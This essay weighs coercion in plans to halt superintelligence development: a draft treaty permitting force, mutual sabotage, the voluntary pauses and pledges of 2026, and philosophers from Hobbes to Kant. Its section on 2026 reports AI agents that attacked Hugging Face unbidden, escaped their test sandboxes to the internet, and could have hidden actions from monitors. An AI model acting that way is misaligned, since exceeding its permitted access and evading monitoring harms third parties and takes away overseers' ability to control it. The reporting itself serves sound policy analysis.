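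The draft measures hardware in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia that uses about as much electricity as an American home. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 of these chips must be in a declared site where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk he gave a few months before the report came out, had put the limit at eight, and he and his colleagues describe all their numbers as guesses. But the guess has a basis. They worked out how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the limits on training:

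| Size of cluster (in H100s) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

Someone secretly training a model on 16 chips would need two years to reach the prohibited level, which gives the authorities a fair chance of noticing. With 10,000 chips, it would take little more than a day.

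States outside the treaty would face an embargo. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making them. Members would also need the technical body's permission to sell them any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Cold War export controls on the Communist bloc and recent American controls on AI chips are close precedents for an embargo on strategic goods. But an embargo this wide could badly damage a country that had nothing to do with AI and merely declined to sign.

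Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as an incentive to join, but a country that has imported its processors for decades would see it more as a threat. They also list as an incentive that members can make and own chips "without a protective response from other states", which means without being attacked for it. Promising not to attack a country if it complies is a threat by any normal baseline.

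### From a question to sanctions

Suppose the American government suspects that Brazil, a member, is hiding a data center. It first asks Brazil for an explanation. Brazil must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, which is half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar request. This step isn't coercive, because Brazil agreed to answer such questions when it joined.

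If the answer is unconvincing, the council can investigate and send inspectors at short notice. If it finds a breach, it can demand extra monitoring or stricter limits on Brazil's AI work. Brazil agreed to this procedure in advance, though not to this particular verdict, and it probably complies partly because it knows what could follow. Mild coercion therefore begins at this stage. Scher mentions Iran, whose 2015 nuclear deal provided for much closer inspections. This is a good precedent, but it also involved pressure, since Iran obtained relief from sanctions in return.

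The council can next require Brazil to give up AI hardware. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships that navies had to scrap, but those ships belonged to the governments that signed. AI chips mostly belong to companies. The council would be coercing the Brazilian government, which would then have to coerce companies that had signed nothing. Like any business whose property the state takes under a law it dislikes, these companies may be able to sue for compensation at home, but they cannot vote out a council that sits abroad.

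After that the council can call for sanctions, which the other members would impose. Sanctions put pressure on a government mainly by making life worse for people who had no part in its decision. Here too there are close precedents, since the United Nations Security Council has restricted trade with North Korea and ordered asset freezes and visa bans. But nearly every country accepted the Security Council's authority when it joined the United Nations. A council of two countries has no comparable authority over a state outside the treaty. Its members could still refuse to trade with that state, as they can today. They could also ask the Security Council to act, and if it agreed, sanctions against that state would be as ordinary as those against North Korea.

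These steps work much less well against the two most important members, the United States and China. The council needs both countries' votes to order a surprise inspection, and apparently also to find a breach. Nothing in the draft bars a country from voting on its own case. If the United States suspected China of cheating, it could ask questions, rely on its own intelligence services and use the inspectors already posted at declared sites, but it could not get the council to condemn China without China's vote. To go further, it would have to act alone, with its own sanctions or by force.

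### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft permits the use of force, which it calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member may take such action if there is credible evidence that a state, or anyone else, is working on superintelligence in violation of the treaty or is about to start. It may act against members or non-members, without the council's prior permission.

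The article allows this use of force only as a last resort, after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to overthrow a government, take resources or annex land. As soon as security permits, the attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended. The council reviews every action afterwards and can respond to an unjustified one with the measures it uses against other breaches.

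A state that ignored these limits would find it harder to call its attack law enforcement, but the limits have gaps. A state may skip the gentler steps in an emergency, and almost any large training run could look like one, because 10,000 chips reach the limit in 28 hours and a suspect has five days just to answer a question. Under the draft, members must also assume that any unauthorised training above the limits, including a run the size of DeepSeek-V3, is aimed at superintelligence. Bombing a data center over a model of that size would hardly be proportionate, but the attacker would not have to prove what the builders intended. Because each council member can block a decision, the council would probably never find the United States or China at fault for a strike.

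A member that cheats has at least agreed to Article XII, while a non-member has agreed to none of the treaty. The technicians inside the building have not agreed to it, whichever country they work in, and the attacker has to spare civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats unspoken. They wrote theirs down because deterrence, which is central to the treaty, works better when everybody knows what will happen, and because a power that is written down can also be limited in writing. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an open threat makes a leader less likely to miscalculate and have to be stopped by force.

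Yudkowsky and Soares expect force to be rare in any case. North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe that leaders who understood superintelligence would avoid it for the same reason. They think people who predict cheating are imagining a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance that AI will bring wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that it will kill everyone. They accept that such a leader might exist, but think he would probably not want to test a coalition of, say, the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain, all of which had said they would treat his project as a threat to their lives.

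This view's strongest answer to the charge that a halt needs enormous coercion is that only a few governments will need coercing if nearly all of them share the fear of frontier AI. But the holdouts would be coerced over a factual question about which they may sincerely disagree, and as things stand, most governments would be holdouts.

### Yudkowsky's airstrikes

Yudkowsky brought the idea of bombing data centers to a wide public in March 2023, when he answered the call for a six-month pause with an essay in TIME magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and governments willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even in a country that had not joined the agreement. He wrote that countries with nuclear weapons should be prepared "to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary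 to reduce the risk from large training runs. This means accepting that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate, not using nuclear weapons on data centers. He wrote that he put the demand so bluntly because people hearing about the danger for the first time deserved an honest account of what stopping it would take.

One reader, replying to a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, said he knew of no treaty that permits force against a state outside it unless that state has attacked a member first. When Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was suggested as a precedent, he answered that it broke international law and that no treaty had authorised it, although he thought Israel had been right to do it. His objection applies equally to Article XII of the draft treaty. The draft treaty improves on the essay by limiting what an attacker may do, and Article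 XII does not mention nuclear risk. But like the essay, it would permit force against states that never signed.

Critics also accused Yudkowsky of encouraging violence in general. He gave his fullest answer three years later, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026). He grants there that the treaty he wants is "an invocation of force", and says it would be beneath him to pretend otherwise. But he argues that lawful force, unlike private violence, is meant to be predictable and avoidable. A company that knows the rules can follow them, and then nobody gets hurt, whereas a person who attacks a researcher or an office offers no such assurance. He also thinks private violence would fail. According to Askwho Casts AI's summary of the piece, he reasons that closing one company or one country's data center would leave the overall course of AI development unchanged.

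The distinction between state enforcement and private violence is sound, but it proves less than Yudkowsky needs. A protection racket can also be predictable and avoidable, since the shopkeeper knows what to pay and when. Lawful force usually requires something more, such as the consent of those it binds, or courts and elections through which they can challenge it. A country that hasn't joined the treaty has been warned, but it hasn't consented as members have. The futility argument also counts against some governments, because one that bombed a rival's data center outside any general agreement would change the course of AI about as little as a private attacker would.

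### Where the precedents run out

Shapira, who hosted the debate between Tegmark and Ball, maintains that violence as a last resort is "just standard for any governance proposal". This is true of laws within a country, where the police will eventually come for someone who keeps ignoring fines, but it is less true of treaties. When the United States concluded that Russia was breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, it left the treaty in 2019 rather than attack the missiles. Leaving is often a reasonable response to a breach, because the violator no longer benefits from the other side's restraint. But it would be useless against a state about to build something that kills everybody. Scher and his colleagues go beyond normal treaty enforcement because of what they believe about superintelligence, and someone who doubts that belief has little reason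 to follow them.

Scher does not claim that the treaty is routine. He told his audience that governments had done similar things "to some extent", but warned them against thinking of it as "a super normal thing". He also listed ways in which AI differs from the subjects of earlier treaties. Private companies build AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. What makes AI useful also makes it dangerous, so its peaceful and harmful uses are harder to separate than those of nuclear technology. Many people do not yet see AI as dangerous, and far more money is at stake than when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. One difference helps his case, which is that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, but a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill its builders along with everyone else. His report adds that a precedent shows only that states can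 adopt a measure, not that the measure will work.

The draft treaty departs most from ordinary arms control in how it treats states that stay out. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. Other countries disapproved, but the NPT gave them no right to bomb the three. The draft treaty's prohibition applies even to states that refuse to join the coalition. Scher and colleagues defend this by saying that a single superintelligence built outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. They cite cases in which states used force against nuclear programs, including the 2025 attacks on Iran, but those governments were not using a power that a treaty gave to all its members.

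Leaving the treaty would not restore a state's freedom either. A member must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, it remains open to attack if it tries to build superintelligence. Most arms control treaties require notice, but the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their terms go further than anything they could readily find in the historical record. They had in mind North Korea, which left the NPT and went on to test nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

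Members must also promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets the treaty's conditions. They may not treat it as aggression or answer it with sanctions. The notes to Article XII give precedents for attacking weapons programs but none for this promise. Few governments would have made one, because a country with its data centers on fire and possibly some of its citizens dead would have to decide that the attack had been proportionate and do nothing. If China and the United States disagreed about that, no court would settle it, and each could block the council's verdict. The promise would not bind non-members, and among members it would probably hold best where the target was weak, in which case it would add little to existing deterrence.

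Some ways of enforcing the treaty would require less of an injured government. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could let each other install switches in their data centers that shut the chips down permanently. Chips could also be made to stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A state that accepted such a device would have consented to the exact means of enforcement, and using it would not require a missile. Scher and colleagues left these ideas out of the draft to keep its deterrent measures to a minimum, though a switch seems a smaller imposition on members than an airstrike. A switch would not help against a country that had built its own chips and never joined the treaty.

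## The view that developers and states can restrain themselves

Some people who fear frontier AI want to slow it down without creating a council that can inspect and punish. They expect companies to hold back when their own systems alarm them, and rival governments to hold back because none of them wants a disaster. Companies and governments tried several forms of self-restraint in 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

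In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that had not called for it. OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also put its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to its own post *Path to Astra* (2026). Under one of its new rules, staff who cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm should pause the activity that triggered it. Anthropic, which had similar but milder incidents, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment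 and security efforts* (2026).

In September a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, that some reached the live internet, and that the company repaired the flaws they found. It restarted training on 1 October, after 11 days, and announced this on 23 October.

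Outsiders could confirm little of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both organisations it had patched everything that affected its working safeguards, but that they had not checked the repairs. OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what would count as safe enough, and whether it had met that standard.

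Still, the company did stop twice, with competitors close behind. It had a good reason of its own, because a developer whose models keep escaping from their tests needs to fix its security whether or not its rivals do. A slowdown meant to protect everybody is harder to sustain, since the company that slows down bears all the losses but shares the benefit with its rivals.

The US government imposed some of that year's stops. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced a delay in the full release of an OpenAI model. These measures restricted access to finished models, but the companies could still train new ones.

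### The promises of 2026

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when Willison wrote about it. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down in case the world needed them, but did not promise to slow down themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. President Trump, who opposes global regulation of AI, did not take up the idea.

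Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
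3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model that escaped had not been released, as Heath (2026) noted in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

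Amodei wants to pace AI development rather than halt it, which he defines as taking enough time to make models safe while training continues. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation that would require outside testing and set speed limits on AI systems that improve their own successors. So within two months, the industry's most prominent advocate of restraint was asking for laws that a state would have to enforce.

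The White House preferred voluntary commitments, and on 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a one-page accord. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, quoted in Nautilus, objected that it lets companies define safety for themselves and sets no consequences for a breach. Desai (2026), whose own firm sells such audits, reasonably asked in *Schellman CEO* who would audit the auditors.

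On 3 December the signatories and the administration added some deadlines. The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of December and minimum standards by the end of January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But a company could keep every promise in the accord and still train the largest model in history, because the accord does not mention pacing.

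The main result between governments was a dialogue on "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the United States and China agreed to it in September and that it was due to meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not limit AI training in either country. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they still disagreed over AI chips and export controls and expected to meet again in Miami in December, according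 to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### When a state would cheat

Suppose that governments did agree to halt, with no council above them. Whether they kept the agreement would depend on what each could gain by breaking it. The following inequality is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. A state cheats if

**B − pL − dS > 0**

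Here B is a state's gain from cheating, p is the chance it assigns to its project causing a catastrophe, L is what it would lose in the catastrophe, d is the chance that others detect the cheating, and S is the sanction they would impose. Suppose B is 100 and L is 1,000. If the state puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, its expected loss is 50, which leaves a gain of 50. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the sanction must reach 100 to cancel that gain. If the state puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, the expected loss is 100, which cancels the gain without any sanction.

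| Chance of catastrophe, as the state sees it | Sanction needed if d = 0.5 | Sanction needed if d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 400 |
| 1% | 180 | 360 |
| 5% | 100 | 200 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

A shared belief in the danger can therefore replace coercion. Only states that do not share it have to be coerced, and the less they believe, the harsher the threat must be. Dean Ball's estimate of 0.01 per cent belongs in practice to the top row. Judging by his public statements, Trump's does too, since Nautilus reports that he has called fears that AI could cause human extinction a "hoax". With even odds of detection, a sanction would have to inflict a loss twice as large as his country's hoped-for gain from AI to deter such a president, and it is hard to think who could impose that on the United States.

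Belief in the danger is not quite enough either, because p has to be the risk that the state's own project adds. A government might think superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe but suspect a rival of building one in secret. Its own project may then add only five percentage points to the risk it already runs, in which case the sanction needed goes back up to 100. Its gain from cheating may also be larger, since it fears what the rival would do with a lead. Two governments that both fear the technology could therefore each conclude that they should build it first.

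For self-restraint to hold, each party has to be fairly sure that the others are holding back. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* records a 2023 debate in which one participant thought that a concrete, detailed statement from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could easily make him 75 per cent confident that it had stopped frontier work, though hardly 95 per cent. That might be enough for one laboratory, but if four developers each made such a promise, and their honesty were independent, the chance that all four were keeping it would be about 32 per cent with 75 per cent confidence in each, and 81 per cent with 95 per cent confidence in each. The participant thought that relying purely on what organisations say would eventually prove fatal, and most plans for a halt add some form of verification.

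Nobody can order a sceptical government to be afraid, and a competitor's warnings are poor evidence. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times dismissed his proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI. Americans have similar suspicions. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. A self-interested warning can be true, but the self-interest gives a government that wants to doubt it an excuse.

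### Stopping while others go on

Companies have less reason than states to restrain themselves. A firm can lose no more than it is worth, however many people a catastrophe kills, so L is far smaller for its shareholders than for a country, unless its managers also count their own lives and everyone else's. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the result in July. Many people in the leading laboratories thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone stopped.

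Anthropic's record is the best evidence for this objection. The company, founded on concern about safety, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped the pledge, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic abandoned the pledge before reaching a point where keeping it might have been expensive.

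Anthropic replied that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the world may be less safe. In terms of the inequality, this means that Anthropic's own project adds little to a danger that others create anyway. Amodei adds in his essays that a leading company can lead its rivals to adopt better practices, because they compete for the same staff and customers, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

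The reply is reasonable, but every other laboratory can give it too, including one that merely finds it convenient, and if they all do, no one stops. The remaining promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they have strong commercial reasons to believe that safe AI is possible. The embedded evaluators may help, since they could tell the public about dangers that a company preferred to overlook, but they cannot make the company stop.

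Participants in the 2023 debate disagreed about whether stopping alone matters. David Manheim, whose essay started the debate, thought that a halt by one company or country would favour the least responsible developers. The participant who trusted detailed promises answered that it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, so a responsible company does no harm by closing. If all the leading companies stopped, this participant added, governments might gain years to agree on a lasting halt. This argument holds only if control is nearly hopeless. Another reply said that companies expecting a six-month pause would keep building data centers and preparing data, then develop AI faster once the pause ended. It compared a 50 per cent chance of controlling AI after three years of steady work with a 10 per cent chance after a two-year pause and an 18-month rush. The numbers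 are made up, but anyone who finds them plausible should prefer no pause to a short one.

Amodei agrees that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from current models, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a temporary slowdown is worth more now than it was in 2023, though a company still gains no more than it did then by slowing down alone.

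### Outcasting

States can add to S without building an army. In *Outcasting* (2011), the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro reply to people who doubt that international law is really law, since it has no police. They argue that a legal system can leave enforcement to its members, who deny a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation, a practice they call outcasting. The World Trade Organization works this way. It cannot seize anyone's goods, but when a member breaks the rules and will not stop, it can authorise the injured member to withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value. Several governments could enforce a halt on AI similarly, by sharing chips, research and market access among themselves and excluding whoever broke it.

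Outcasting avoids force, but whether it coerces a state depends, as with withheld chips, on what the state could already count on. If the members of a halt share safety research that exists only because they pool their work, a state that leaves loses something it never had a claim to outside the group, so excluding it isn't coercion. If the members also cut off medicines or ordinary trade that the state relied on long before the halt, and the state gives in, they have coerced it.

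It can also lead to force. Medieval Iceland, one of Hathaway and Shapiro's examples, had courts but no police, and a court could declare a man an outlaw. Anyone could then kill him without penalty, because he had lost the protection of the law. A treaty that promised only its members safety from attack would put non-members in a somewhat similar position.

The sanction can never exceed the value of the lost benefits. Suppose membership is worth 60 to the state that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent. With even odds of detection, its expected loss from exclusion is only 30, less than the 50 it expects to gain, so it cheats. Its partners would have to raise the chance of detection above 83 per cent to deter it. A small country that buys all its chips abroad might well value membership at more than 100. The United States and China depend less on other countries' goodwill, and their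 restraint matters most. States that outcast an offender also lose their own trade with it, so each would rather leave the outcasting to the others.

### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence between the great powers. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin by spying on it and secretly spoiling its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and finally bomb the data centers. Since every state can foresee this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang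 believe that the great powers are already roughly in this position, and they want to make it more stable, for instance by moving data centers away from cities and making clear beforehand which steps would provoke which response.

The threat of sabotage is a way to stop a sudden bid for power, and it would permit a good deal of frontier development short of that. Unlike a nuclear power, which can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, a saboteur has to strike first, against a state that has attacked no one, and has to guess how close that state's project is to success.

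Most critics doubt that anyone could guess a rival's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Jason Ross Arnold raises this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A rival can photograph a data center from space, but a decisive advance might be a better algorithm, which can't be photographed. David Abecassis, one of the four who drafted the treaty with an Executive Council, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a clear line, and that rivals must be able to see someone approaching it in time to act. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubted that the threat of sabotage could be as clear and credible as that of nuclear retaliation. A state would attack needlessly if it overestimated its rival's progress, or too late if it underestimated it.

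Defenders can answer that sabotage need not be certain to deter, because few governments would spend hundreds of billions on a project their enemies might well wreck. They can add that nuclear deterrence also began with poor intelligence and unclear limits. It did, but governments went through some dangerous years while they learned, and each mistake with AI could be a cyberattack on the electricity supply of a nuclear-armed state.

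Mutual sabotage needs no common enforcer. Power stays divided among states that can check one another, which should appeal to those who fear a world government. But it relies more heavily on threats than the draft treaty does. The treaty at least limits what an attacker may do, while under mutual sabotage each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, and the rival hasn't agreed to any of this.

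## Whether using coercion to prevent coercion is a contradiction

The complaint that nobody can consistently use coercion to prevent coercion is much older than the debate about AI. It can be made against every government, because governments protect people from violence largely by threatening violence against those who use it. Philosophers have put the problem in several ways. A few of these versions describe a real contradiction, but most describe a sacrifice that someone has to make or a possible danger.

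### Classic forms of the paradox

Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a government would live in constant fear of one another and could not rely on promises. In a passage from *Leviathan* (1651), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion*, he argues that whoever keeps his side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed "without the fear of some coercive Power". His remedy is for everyone to give up private force and submit to a sovereign who holds all of it. The sovereign can end violence among his subjects because he can do more violence than any of them.

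Hobbes wanted to keep people safe, not to abolish coercion, so he did not contradict himself by relying on it. He thought that even a promise made out of fear was binding, at least if it saved the person's life and no sovereign forbade it. John Locke objected that submitting to an absolute ruler would make people less safe. He wrote that a man is much worse off under the arbitrary power of one ruler who commands 100,000 men than under that of 100,000 separate individuals. The two men disagreed about whether organised or unorganised violence is more dangerous, and since civil wars and tyrannies have both killed enormous numbers of people, neither was obviously wrong.

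Jean-Jacques Rousseau was unwilling to trade freedom for safety. According to the University of Sussex's *An Introduction to Kant's Political Philosophy, via Rousseau*, he was the first to state explicitly that political right rests on human freedom. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he asked how people could live under laws and still be as free as before. He answered that citizens should make the laws together, so that each obeys only the general will, which aims at the common good. The others must compel anyone who refuses to obey, and Rousseau says this only means that he will be "forced to be free".

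On one reading, the man who refuses really wants the law, whatever he says, so nobody is coercing him. Isaiah Berlin attacked arguments of this kind in a lecture that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes. He allowed that someone might coerce me for my own good, and that I might benefit, but he thought it quite different to claim that I am not being coerced because I have willed the thing without knowing it. Berlin was right, since a government could use that claim to excuse anything. But Rousseau also argued, more modestly, that laws binding everyone protect each citizen from depending on anyone else's favour. A man who would like to be the only one exempt from the law is coerced when he has to obey it, and he is also safer from his neighbours because they have to obey it too. These two effects are compatible, although Rousseau's phrase makes them sound paradoxical.

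Karl Popper's versions, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), concern ideals pursued without limit. His paradox of freedom is that if nobody restrains anyone, the strong are free to enslave the weak, so unlimited freedom leads to very little freedom. His paradox of tolerance is that a society which tolerates even those who mean to destroy tolerance will probably lose it. Popper thought it unwise to suppress intolerant opinions while argument and public opinion could keep them in check, but he claimed a right to use force against people who refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer arguments with fists or pistols. Both paradoxes are predictions about how people will behave, since unlimited freedom would do no harm in a society without bullies.

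The economist Friedrich Hayek came closest to stating a literal contradiction when he wrote in *Liberty and Liberties* (1960) that coercion cannot be avoided altogether "because the only way to prevent it is by the threat of coercion". He defended the remark against Ronald Hamowy's criticism in *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique*, which Liberty Fund reprinted in 1981. He says complete freedom might exist in a society whose members all kept a moral code against coercion, but until somebody knows how to produce such a society, people can only reduce coercion, not eliminate it.

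Hayek slightly overstated his claim that only the threat of coercion can prevent coercion. A locked door or a fast horse can protect someone without threatening anybody. But few people could live safely behind locks alone, so his conclusion that some coercion is necessary still holds. It is also consistent, because he accepted some coercion in order to reduce the total amount.

But Hayek saw a danger in this reasoning. If officials may coerce people whenever it is necessary to prevent worse coercion, somebody has to judge when it is necessary, and everyone else is subject to that person's opinion. He therefore wanted governments to coerce only under general rules that people know in advance and that apply equally to all. People can plan around such rules, and will seldom be coerced unless they have knowingly put themselves in that position. Hayek conceded that general rules can still be oppressive,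 citing religious laws and Prohibition, so he also required that the general purpose of the rules be to prevent worse coercion. The two conditions make it harder for officials to invent an emergency, though legislators can still write a bad rule for a purpose that sounds good.

### Kant's argument

Immanuel Kant tried to show that coercion of the right kind takes nothing away from freedom. Kant, in *The Science of Right* (1797), which more recent translators call the *Doctrine of Right*, gives the argument in a few lines of the introduction. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

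1. An action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a law that applies to all.
2. A wrong action is one that cannot, so it is a hindrance to freedom under such a law.
3. Coercion is also a hindrance to freedom.
4. Whatever resists a hindrance to some effect helps to bring the effect about.
5. Coercion that resists a wrong action is therefore a hindrance to a hindrance of freedom, and is consistent with freedom under a universal law.
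6. To have a right is therefore also to have authority to compel anyone who violates it.

Suppose a man locks his neighbour in a cellar, and the police break down the door and hold him down while the neighbour gets out. Kant defines freedom as independence from other people's choices, so far as everyone can have it equally. The man never had a right to lock anyone up, so the police take away nothing that was his under a law that applies equally to everyone. A navy that frees the captives on a slave ship can give the same justification. Kant's own example is a debt. A creditor's right to his money means that the debtor can rightly be made to pay, whether or not he feels obliged to.

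The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* adds that the wrongdoer loses exactly as much freedom as the victim gains. This is plausible while the police are in the cellar, but a thief who spends two years in prison for a one-minute theft loses more freedom than anyone gains. Kant's argument doesn't need the two amounts to be equal, because it depends on whether the thief had a right to do what he did. The argument fits prevention better than punishment, since by the time of the trial there is no longer a theft to hinder. Kant justified punishment separately, by the criminal's guilt. He thought that punishing people merely to deter others would use them as means, although the state could welcome the added security. The six steps also don't determine how much force is too much. A policeman who shot a trespasser would be hindering a hindrance, so a separate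 argument is needed to explain why he shouldn't.

The argument assumes that the person coerced has done wrong or is doing it. Kant tests this with a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing another man off a plank. The victim has not attacked anyone, so Kant denies that there can be a right to use violence against him. No court could usefully punish the survivor, because the threat of an uncertain death sentence would not outweigh the certainty of drowning. But this only exempts him from punishment, and Kant insists that necessity cannot make a wrong lawful.

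Kant also assumes a public authority. Without one, each person has to rely on his own judgement of what is right, and the strongest impose theirs on the rest. Kant thought people had a duty to leave this condition by forming a state, and were entitled to force the unwilling to join them. This is hard to reconcile with the case of the plank, because a man who wants to live near others without submitting to their courts may not have hurt anybody. Kant answers that the man's neighbours are never secure while he remains the judge of his own disputes with them. That seems fair, but it greatly widens the idea of a wrong, since others may now coerce the man for leaving them exposed to what he might decide to do.

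Kant left the authority itself almost free from coercion. In his essay *Theory and Practice*, quoted in *Kant’s Justification of State Authority and Its Limits*, only the head of state can rightfully coerce others, and nobody can rightfully coerce him. Kant allowed citizens to criticise the ruler in print and a parliament to refuse him money, but he denied them any right to rebel. He argued that settling a dispute between the people and the ruler would require a judge above both, who would then be the real sovereign. This is a good reason to think that the chain of enforcers has to end somewhere, but it does not protect the subjects of a bad ruler, and Locke's objection to Hobbes applies to Kant as well.

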